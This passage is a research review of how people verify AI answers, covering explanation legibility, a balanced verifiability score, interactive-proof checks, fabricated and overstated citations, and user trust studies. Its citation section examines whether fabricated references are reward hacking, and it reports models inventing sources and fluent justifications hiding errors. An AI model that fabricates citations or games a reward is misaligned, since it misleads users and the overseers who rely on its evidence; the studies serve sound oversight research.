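Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose because the same text had to both help the model reach the answer and explain it to a reader. They suggested having a second model rewrite the working. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. In their setup, a solver trained only for correctness writes a solution, and a translator rewrites it for the verifier without changing the answer.

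The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. The comparison may overstate the translator's advantage, because the prover in the original game couldn't reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of the gap.

The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. For a wrong answer, a convincing write-up earns less reward as it becomes more convincing, but a write-up with a below-average score earns even less. Training can therefore still favour moderately convincing explanations of wrong answers. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could find the errors in them.

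### Measuring whether a justification helps

A justification here means the reasoning or explanation that a model shows with its answer. Justifications that persuade people to accept right answers may also persuade them to accept wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that separates helping people from persuading them.

A rater, either a person or a model, first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. They then collect judgements made with the justification and calculate the share of correct judgements in each group. The balanced verifiability score is the average of the four shares.

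The invented example below has 100 answers, of which 90 are right. One rater accepts any answer that comes with a justification, and the other reads the justifications critically.

| Answer | Judged correctly without the justification? | Number of answers | Accepts everything: correct judgements | Reads critically: correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 80 | 80 (1.00) | 76 (0.95) |
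| Right | No | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 7 (0.70) |
| Wrong | Yes | 5 | 0 (0.00) | 4 (0.80) |
| Wrong | No | 5 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.60) |
| Overall accuracy | | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced score | | | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Both raters are correct 90% of the time. The one who accepts everything misses every error and scores 0.50, the same as random guessing. The critical reader catches seven of the ten errors and scores 0.76.

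The score gives ten wrong answers as much total weight as ninety right ones, which makes sense if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer. But the weights don't change with the stakes, so missing an error in a prescription counts the same as missing one in a trivia answer.

### Can models stand in for human raters?

Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The students had passed a maths test and could already judge most answers unaided. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, written explanations also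 did no better than no explanations.

The rest of the study used three small models as raters: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To see whether the models could replace people, the researchers measured their agreement with the students using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models judged bare answers, kappa was only 0.065 if they didn't reason first and 0.481 if they did. When they saw the justification but didn't reason first, it was 0.501. Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement, although statisticians usually describe a kappa of about 0.5 as moderate.

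The researchers used the last two settings for their main results, so the raters reasoned before judging a bare answer but not before judging a justified one. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of the justification. When the models could reason in both settings, justifications raised their accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%, but the students showed no such improvement. The human study also covered only maths, whereas the models also rated answers to general knowledge questions. The scores are therefore better evidence of which errors small models can detect than of which errors people can.

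### Better models, less visible errors

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through post-training. Accuracy rose a great deal, by up to 56 percentage points on grade-school maths, but the balanced score hardly changed and sometimes fell.

On the maths problems, the score peaked after the models had learned to imitate good answers, then declined when developers trained them on preferences between answers. The decline was mostly among wrong answers. Raters missed some of Tulu's wrong answers when they saw no justification. With the justification, they caught 71.7% of these before preference training, but only 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes clues that an answer is wrong.

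The same pattern appeared across seven models of different sizes. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest balanced scores, and OLMo 2, one of the weakest, often had the highest. The gap again came mainly from wrong answers.

Part of this may be unrelated to how the models write. A strong model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting answers by the rater's first judgement corrects for some of this difference, but only roughly. A model that gets 95% of a benchmark's 200 questions right also has only about ten wrong answers, and these determine half of its score. Whatever the cause, users of a strong model will still find its remaining errors hard to see in the explanation.

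### Adding outside information

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, more formal language and simpler language, and all three lowered the scores on grade-school maths, by up to 0.080. Making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low also did little, and hedging every answer worked at least as well, because the models' confidence often didn't show when they were wrong.

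Two methods did raise the scores, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For maths, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they differed. This raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083. The method didn't work consistently for factual questions, perhaps because several attempts can contain the same false claim.

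For factual questions, the researchers split the justification into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. They inserted notes next to any claim it marked as incorrect or impossible to verify. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086. These notes partly replace the rater's checking, since a rater can reject an answer just because a note marks one of its claims as wrong. The method also needs a better checker than the model that wrote the answer, and for the strongest model, the only ones available are outside sources and people.

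Both methods rewrite finished answers. Zhu and colleagues propose training a model to raise the balanced score, but nobody did so in the study. Developers who try this would be wise to use human raters at least some of the time, because a model could otherwise learn to expose only the errors that model raters notice.

### Many small checks or one large check

A reader can also question the model instead of working through a finished derivation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats this as a version of the interactive proof. In computer science, this is a method in which a weak verifier tests a claim by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. The paper allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes, whereas classical theory assumes the verifier makes none.

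The method depends on checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. Suppose a model draws up a conference timetable and claims it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the timetable must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it, but that chance could be zero if the model chose what to show.

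Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes a single check with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Multiplying these figures over several checks gives an upper bound on the chance of accepting a false claim. But a true claim must also pass every check. If the model gives an adequate response with probability at least *a*, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*a* × *c*)ⁿ. Adding checks therefore makes it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but more likely that a true one is rejected.

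Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a claim about the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The reviewer can either multiply the matrices in full or use a random test that takes much less arithmetic and catches a wrong product at least half the time. The reviewer has the same total effort in both cases, and the researchers assume that each small check succeeds about 99% of the time and the full multiplication 93.8% of the time.

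| Review | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| Target | at most 5% | at least 90% |
| Full multiplication | up to 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five random checks | up to 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets. Four would let through too many wrong products, and six would reject too many correct ones. The small checks work better than the large one because each is so much easier that the reviewer can split their effort and still get all five right. Experts gain less from splitting their effort because they can do the large check more reliably.

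The result depends on the assumed difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets, with at most 3.4% of wrong products accepted.

Small checks can also be a poor choice. If the organiser does each check properly 90% of the time, random checking of the timetable with 100 requirements would need 332 checks to reach the 5% target. Going through the list once would take only 100, although the organiser could still miss a clash.

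The reviewer could set the target according to the stakes. If the small matrix checks stayed as reliable, ten of them would lower the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 0.1%, but they would take twice the effort and risk rejecting nearly a fifth of correct products. This would be a practical way to demand stronger support for a riskier claim. However, it works only where someone can design checks with a known detection rate, and asking a model to defend a prescription doesn't provide one.

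### The missing human error rates

Zhang and colleagues tested a looser form of questioning in which Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to difficult science questions. Haiku accepted 7 of 47 wrong answers without revision, compared with 101 of 151 right ones. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. These conversations didn't use checks with known detection rates, and they don't show how often a person would make a mistake.

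Nobody has measured the human error rates that the theory depends on, and the 99% and 93.8% in the matrix example are assumptions. Researchers would have to measure how often people carry out a particular check correctly and how that rate changes with effort, expertise, fatigue and the amount of material they must keep in mind. An average rate wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee has to hold even when a model presents accurate information confusingly.

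Splitting up an argument may also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable. They propose a study that compares one large check, small checks on evidence laid out in advance, and small checks on evidence the model supplies on request, giving people the same claims and total time in each case.

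## Fabricated and overstated citations: what happens when nobody checks the source

Rewarding a model for evidence only works if someone checks the evidence. If raters give credit for a citation without opening it, an invented reference gets the same reward as a real one, and post-training may teach the model to invent more. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compares this explanation with the more common view that models invent references because they don't know enough real ones. Zain Naboulsi preregistered the study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers, and reported the results in November 2026.

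### How the study worked

Naboulsi put together 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions called for a well-known work, 100 called for a real but obscure one, and 100 had no correct citation because they asked about something that doesn't exist.

The obscure questions were a way to tell the two explanations apart. A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure work, so these questions should be about as hard for it as the unanswerable ones. If lack of knowledge alone explains fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both. Naboulsi predicted instead that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions.

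The main analysis used 12 checkpoints, or saved copies of a model from particular points in its training. They came from three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had four checkpoints: a base model trained only to predict text, a later version trained to imitate good answers, one also trained on preferences between answers, and the final release.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question. The second also asked for at least two academic citations, and the third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three detailed paragraphs but didn't mention sources.

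This produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up their citations in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search then judged those the databases had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was, so an answer with no citations counted as free of fabrication.

### More training, more fabrication

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the increase had happened by the time the models had learned to imitate good answers. This makes rewards a less likely explanation, because imitation training doesn't use a reward, although the example answers may have come from models trained with one.

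Base models seldom cite anything, so their low figure doesn't mean that they are careful. One gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version of the same model.

The clearest result comes from giving the same checkpoint different prompts. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, so any change must come from the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes.

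Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, which reduced this difference to 41.5 points. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 47.8% of its answers to the plain questions and in 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Nobody knows why it behaved like a post-trained model. In both analyses, post-trained models fabricated more when the prompt asked for sources, but base models don't always fabricate less.

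Longer answers have more room for citations, so the request for citations might have raised fabrication just by making answers longer. The fourth prompt tests this by asking for a long answer. Among post-trained models, asking for citations led to 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer, or 12.6 points under the original analysis plan. Both figures are well above five points, the minimum Naboulsi set in advance for attributing the increase to the request for citations rather than to length.

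The two figures differ because the original plan accepted every citation that the databases had confirmed. Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. The larger figure comes from having the language model re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations. The correction also affects the other results, and without it the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points.

The third prompt, with its statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, also had a large effect. Only 31.9% of answers cited anything, compared with 67.7% for the question alone.

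### What a careless judge would reward

Naboulsi also tested whether a judge that never looks up sources would prefer the models that fabricate more. For each answer, a simple preference model received the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked, but not whether the sources existed. After training on one group of models, it compared answers from the base and final versions of another group and preferred the final version 86% of the time.

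Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the preference model favoured the final version only 52% of the time. Rewarding a model for the number of citations could therefore encourage fabrication even if the invented references don't look especially convincing. The experiment doesn't show that the developers of these models used such a reward.

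### The failed prediction

The study's main prediction about training failed. Fabrication rose about as steeply on the obscure questions as on the well-known ones. It rose more slowly on the unanswerable questions, perhaps because it started higher there.

This failure was hard to interpret at first because Naboulsi had planned to use 23 checkpoints but ran only 12, which gave a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Three extra checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. This is reasonable evidence that post-training raises fabrication generally and doesn't concentrate it on questions with obscure answers. Reward hacking remains possible, but the study didn't find the specific pattern that was supposed to distinguish it.

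Instruction-following could also explain the results. Post-trained models do what users ask more reliably than base models. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't search, it can comply only from memory, and may invent a reference when it can't recall a real one. This could happen even if training never rewarded fabrication. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the full explanation, but not instruction-following.

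Older models also followed instructions about citations while giving mostly sources that couldn't be confirmed. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models without search tools to support answers to 144 questions. When the researchers restricted sources to a range of recent years, the share of Claude Sonnet's citations that their software matched to a real work fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, though only 1.5% of its citations broke the date limit. The software's labels agreed with human labels on 75 of 100 citations, so these percentages are rough.

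To find out whether rewards cause fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward and keep the rest of training the same. They could train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for including citations and the other only for citations that exist. If the first copy fabricated more often when asked for sources, the reward would be the likely cause. Naboulsi says an experiment on the reward is necessary but did not run one.

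### How reliable the measurements are

Naboulsi was the only person who labelled citations by hand, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed. In a check of 150 citations against Naboulsi's labels, the automatic pipeline caught about 78% of the fabrications, and about 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

The language model that judged the citations also became stricter partway through the work. The share it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Tests found no sign that this distorted the comparison between training stages, but results were mixed for the comparison between prompts. The large differences are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates. The study didn't include closed models such as Claude or GPT.

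### References from memory

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did include closed models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, but gave them a different task. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated, so the models had no real reference to recover.

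Overall, 55.4% of the responses gave a reference whose title the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time, so its references were more likely to exist even though its overall rate was higher. For a doctor, declining is still much better than inventing a paper, although many scoring systems give no credit for declining.

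References to real papers often contained invented details. Among those with a real title and a working identifier, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the rest. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

Averaging these rates with Naboulsi's would be a mistake because the studies counted different things. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference at a time, while Naboulsi counted answers with at least one fabricated citation, so an answer with more citations was more likely to be counted. The studies also define fabrication differently. If a model gives a real title and a working identifier but lists another paper's authors, Topaz and colleagues count the source as real, while Naboulsi's judge would classify the citation as fabricated.

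### Real papers that don't support the claim

Models with search tools can look up references instead of recalling them. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three open models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unsettled research questions. The models cited 4,863 identifiers for papers and clinical trials, and only about 0.7% didn't exist. This task differs from the others in too many ways to credit search for the whole improvement, but invented references were no longer the main problem.

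A larger share of the real papers didn't support the claims that cited them. GLM-5.1, a language model given the title and abstract of each cited record, rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 37.4% as fully supporting it. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 10.6% as not supporting the claim.

In one case, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, and cited a study of eyes that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, but the identifier belonged to the eye study. A reader who opened the link would notice at once, while software that checks only whether the paper exists would approve the citation.

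The true rate of unsupportive citations is uncertain because no medical expert has checked the models' judgements. A non-expert reviewed 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had rejected or disagreed about, and found 6 unsupportive. GLM-5.1 had rejected 18 of these and Claude Opus 4.7 had rejected 11. Jeong points out that the models may have been too strict, or that the non-expert may have accepted papers merely because they were on the right topic.

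The same problem could spread through training data. Jeong also examined reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all of the papers cited in them existed, but a model judged that about 74% of the citations didn't support the claim. A developer who trained a model to imitate such answers would teach it to cite real papers for claims they don't support.

### Claims stronger than their source

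A source can be on the right topic but too weak to support the claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, call the strength of a claim its force. In one of their examples, a source says taking sodium valproate during pregnancy is "associated with" up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child. A claim that the drug "results in" that risk has more force than the source, because an association alone doesn't establish a cause. The stronger claim may be true, but a reader would need other evidence to know.

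The researchers study five ways of overstating a source: presenting an association as a cause, a possibility as a certainty, a finding about one group as a general rule, an old fact as current, or a range as an exact number. Some of the details that these overstatements remove are the kind that Liu, Chong and colleagues trained models to preserve in safety regulations. A model can easily drop such details when it shortens a passage.

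Wang and colleagues built 198 pairs of claims to test whether language models notice such changes. Both claims in a pair cited the same passage, but one was accurate and the other overstated the passage in a single respect. Four models judged how well the passage supported each claim. They failed to score the accurate claim higher in 47.2% of cases. The researchers counted ties as failures because a tie gives no reason to choose the accurate wording.

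A crude program that counted shared words did better, failing on 32.8% of pairs. When the researchers told the models to check whether a claim was stronger than its source, the models' failure rate fell to 24.5%. A shorter instruction that didn't list the five kinds of overstatement worked just as well. The researchers chose pairs to expose this weakness, so the rates don't measure how often models overstate sources in everyday answers.

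The result matters for training because rewards such as EvidenceRL's rely on a model to judge whether evidence supports an answer. If the judge scores both versions equally, the reward doesn't favor keeping a qualification such as "in adults". Developers could at least instruct the judge to compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the source. This takes almost no effort, though the judges in this experiment still failed on about a quarter of the pairs.

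### Automatic checkers and false alarms

Academic conferences already use software to look for fabricated references. The company GPTZero audited papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841. Another conference, ICLR, automatically screened its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported a significant rate of false alarms.

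*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries whose correct labels were known. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of real references. These false alarms matter a lot because most references are real. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated, a share the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

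| Checker | Fabricated references found (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro produces the most reliable flags of the four, but it misses about half of the fabrications. Someone still has to check every flag by hand, because a false flag could amount to an accusation of misconduct.

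Letting a model search databases can make false alarms more common. In one test, a lookup tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate from 12.7% to 43.1%. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers. Temporary failures can also mislead a checker. Jeong's first count of non-existent identifiers was more than ten times too high because it included refused requests as if they were missing records.

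Recent papers are another common source of error. When it could not look papers up, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers in the main test and 75.9% in a set of newer ones, many of which had probably appeared too late to be in its training data.

Kim and colleagues got better results by having conventional software check each reference first and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. The best version found 99% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real references, so about 35% of its flags would be right in the example above. But the researchers developed the software alongside the test and expect it to do worse elsewhere.

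The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as fabricated. A real paper listed under the wrong conference might count as a fabrication or a careless mistake, and conferences haven't agreed on a definition. Kim and colleagues label each kind of error separately so that others can apply their own definition.

A developer might also be able to detect suspicious citations from a model's internal activity. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on this activity in one 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. The classifier ranked a fabricated citation as more suspicious than a real one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance, so the method needs citations in its training data. The method might help software decide which references to look up first, but nobody has shown that it works on larger models.

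The number of false alarms worth tolerating depends on the stakes. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would take about 48 minutes for every fabrication found, and checking DeepSeek-V3.2's would take more than three hours. The editor of a clinical guideline might accept 48 minutes, but the writer of a pub quiz wouldn't. The guideline editor would also need to read the sources, because these checkers examine only bibliographic details.

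## Experiments on which kinds of support help people catch errors

A model can help readers judge whether a source backs a claim by showing the whole source, a few passages from it, or its own explanation of why the claim is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. The explanations saved the most time but left people much worse at spotting wrong answers.

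### Articles, passages and explanations

The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, recruited 162 American adults online. Each participant judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of them were plausible but false answers that the researchers had asked a model to write. For example, one article said that feeding the predators of a rare Scottish grouse cut nest predation from 53% to 22%, while the false answer reported a 70% drop in predator sightings.

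Each participant had only one kind of support. A third could open the full article. Another third could read the three paragraphs that search software rated as sharing the most relevant words with the answer. The rest could read an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
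| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimated rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The difference between passages and the full article in errors caught is small enough that it could be chance, but the drop with explanations is too large to be chance.

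Overall accuracy hides this drop because most answers were right. Zhu and colleagues' balanced score addresses this problem by giving right answers and wrong answers equal weight as groups. Weighted this way, people's accuracy was about 82% with either the article or the passages, and about 69% with the explanations. People with explanations were also just as confident in their judgements as everyone else, so they didn't realise how much they were missing.

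People who read passages also rejected more right answers. Suppose someone checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and behaves as the participants did. With passages, they would catch about 40 errors and reject about 150 right answers. With explanations, they would catch about 20 errors and reject about 18 right answers. If each rejected answer takes ten minutes to look into, at the earlier rate of £60 an hour, using passages costs roughly £1,650 more in total and catches 20 more errors. Passages are therefore worth using if a missed error costs more than about £80, as it would for the prescription but not the pub quiz. This threshold is only illustrative, because readers may well behave differently when errors are this rare.

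When the answer was a short fact, such as a location, accuracy was similar whatever people had to read. When it was a list or summary, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations and somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may be enough to confirm a drug's dose, but a summary of its risks could draw on the whole leaflet.

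### Why the explanations misled people

The result is probably due partly to how the researchers produced the explanations. They gave a model the article and an answer and told it to justify the answer, whether or not it was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why, and the researchers kept those responses. In the other cases, participants read an argument for a wrong answer. They had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to think the model had tried to check it. A model that did try to check the answers might mislead people less often.

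Irons and colleagues offer a more general reason, based on earlier research into automation. Tools that gather information usually help people, while tools that recommend a decision can make them pay less attention and miss the tool's mistakes. Explanations are closer to the second kind, because they include a judgement that readers of passages would have to make themselves.

Participants rated the explanations no more trustworthy than other participants rated the article or the passages, but they gave higher trust ratings to the AI that had supplied the answers. The researchers suggest that people who accept more answers conclude that the AI must be accurate, and may then check it less carefully.

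One proposal is to ask the model for evidence without a verdict, or for the case on both sides. Earlier studies found that seeing arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

The researchers excluded results from articles where a participant had opened too little of the support. The experiment therefore shows how well people judge answers when they look at the support, but not how often they would choose to look.

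### Less trust, but no more editing

Support can also make readers warier without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks claims that no paper supports. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't show.

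The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars missions and the other defending one of those papers against criticism. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface that linked sentences to the original text.

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than with the simpler interface (4.22). But they kept about as much of the draft either way, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means no edits. Their confidence in the finished text also hardly differed.

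Time pressure probably contributed. The researchers asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the papers were 11 to 16 pages long. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one said it made them depend on the AI more and check less. The software was also slow to respond, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the simpler interface. The study didn't compare different time limits, so the participants' comments about time are the main evidence that time pressure contributed.

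The editing score is also a crude measure of whether people caught errors. Deleting the one false sentence in a draft would barely change the score, while polishing the style throughout would change it a lot. Nobody graded the finished texts. The warnings could also be wrong, and participants had no easy way to tell an unsupported claim from one whose evidence the software had missed. In tests on two other sets of scientific texts, the software found 62% and 88% of the claims listed in the datasets.

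### Links that people trust but rarely check

Most chatbots and search engines offer simpler support than PaperTrail, often just a link beside a sentence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 American adults rate answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and varied what appeared with the answers. Adding links raised trust slightly, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, although the links did not make the text more accurate.

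Faulty links raised trust about as much as valid ones. However, for seven of the nine questions, the researchers replaced only one link per answer with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. For the other two, on inflation and adult vaccines, Google's answers already contained invented references. The experiment therefore shows that one bad link among several makes little difference to trust, but not that people would trust a list of entirely fake sources.

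Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, every citation was a web address chosen at random from those returned for other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, probably because anyone who moved the mouse over a citation could see that the address was unrelated to the question.

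Even the relevant citations weren't the chatbot's sources. The researchers had found them by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer. These citations increased trust even though they lacked what Wallat and colleagues call faithfulness.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976). Across all ten questions, 42% of the people who saw citations did this at least once. Hovering reveals only the address, so these figures overstate how many people read a source. Pew's figure for clicks on sources in Google's summaries is lower, at 1%, as one would expect because clicking takes more effort than hovering.

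Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as people checking answers they already distrust. But finding an irrelevant citation could also have caused the distrust, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose when to check.

Warning people about particular sentences lowered their trust, whereas adding links raised it. Li and Aral highlighted statements in green if Google had found similar content, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The highlights lowered average trust by 0.16 points, and trust was lower still when only the orange ones appeared. This could be useful if people became warier of just the orange sentences, but the study can't show whether they did, because participants rated each answer as a whole.

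### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong AI answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort to them. In their account, a person chooses whether to rely on the AI, do the task alone or check the AI's work, based on which seems most worth the effort. They therefore expect an explanation to help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as working out the answer.

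Their maze experiments tested this by varying the difficulty, the payment and the style of explanation. With no explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference on either. On the hardest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted.

Making the error obvious helped even more. One version turned the AI's route blue from the point where it illegally crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, participants could give up part of their payment to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions, so they valued support that was easy to check.

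The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment fit this account. They took less time to use than the full article, and people caught about as many errors with them. The explanations are harder to reconcile with it. They were the quickest to use, but people caught the fewest errors with them. In a maze, a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall, so anyone who follows it carefully will find the mistake, but a written argument for a wrong answer may have no visible flaw, especially when the reader can't open the source.

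The explanations helped people decide faster, but didn't make it easier to find out whether the answer was right. Time per judgement is therefore a misleading measure of the effort of verification unless researchers also count the errors people catch. Zhu and colleagues' study also suggests that extra reasoning doesn't always make a check more effective, since undergraduates judged maths answers no better with justifications than without.

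The account can also explain why PaperTrail changed trust but not editing. Lower trust should make checking seem more worthwhile, but the participants had little time and nothing to lose if they missed an error. Likewise, Ding and colleagues' participants gained nothing by checking, so most didn't even move the mouse. The links may also have reassured them.

But these explanations come after the fact, and it is easy to blame any failure to check on effort or benefits that nobody measured. The maze results are better evidence for the account because the researchers directly varied the effort required and the payments. Even there, the account predicts only when people will try to check, and doesn't cover whether they can recognise a check that doesn't work.

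### Do people check more when the stakes are higher?

The closest test is the maze experiment in which a larger bonus led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their findings may not apply when the stakes are high. People often treat gains and losses differently, so a small bonus may not affect checking in the same way as the risk of a serious loss, such as a wrong prescription. Important questions can also be difficult, and difficulty made people rely on the AI more. A patient reading about a drug interaction has a strong reason to check but may find the source hard to understand.

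*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly from Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday habits. Of these, 11% said they didn't verify answers at all, and a quarter said they decided whether to check based on the possible consequences. They were more likely to verify something for a university essay, for example, than a piece of trivia. One participant reported checking more when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical.

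Others checked mainly when an answer seemed strange or unclear, which is a poor way to find errors that are fluently written. Few of the participants who never checked explained why. One had assumed that ChatGPT was reputable, and another trusted it to take information from valid Google sources.

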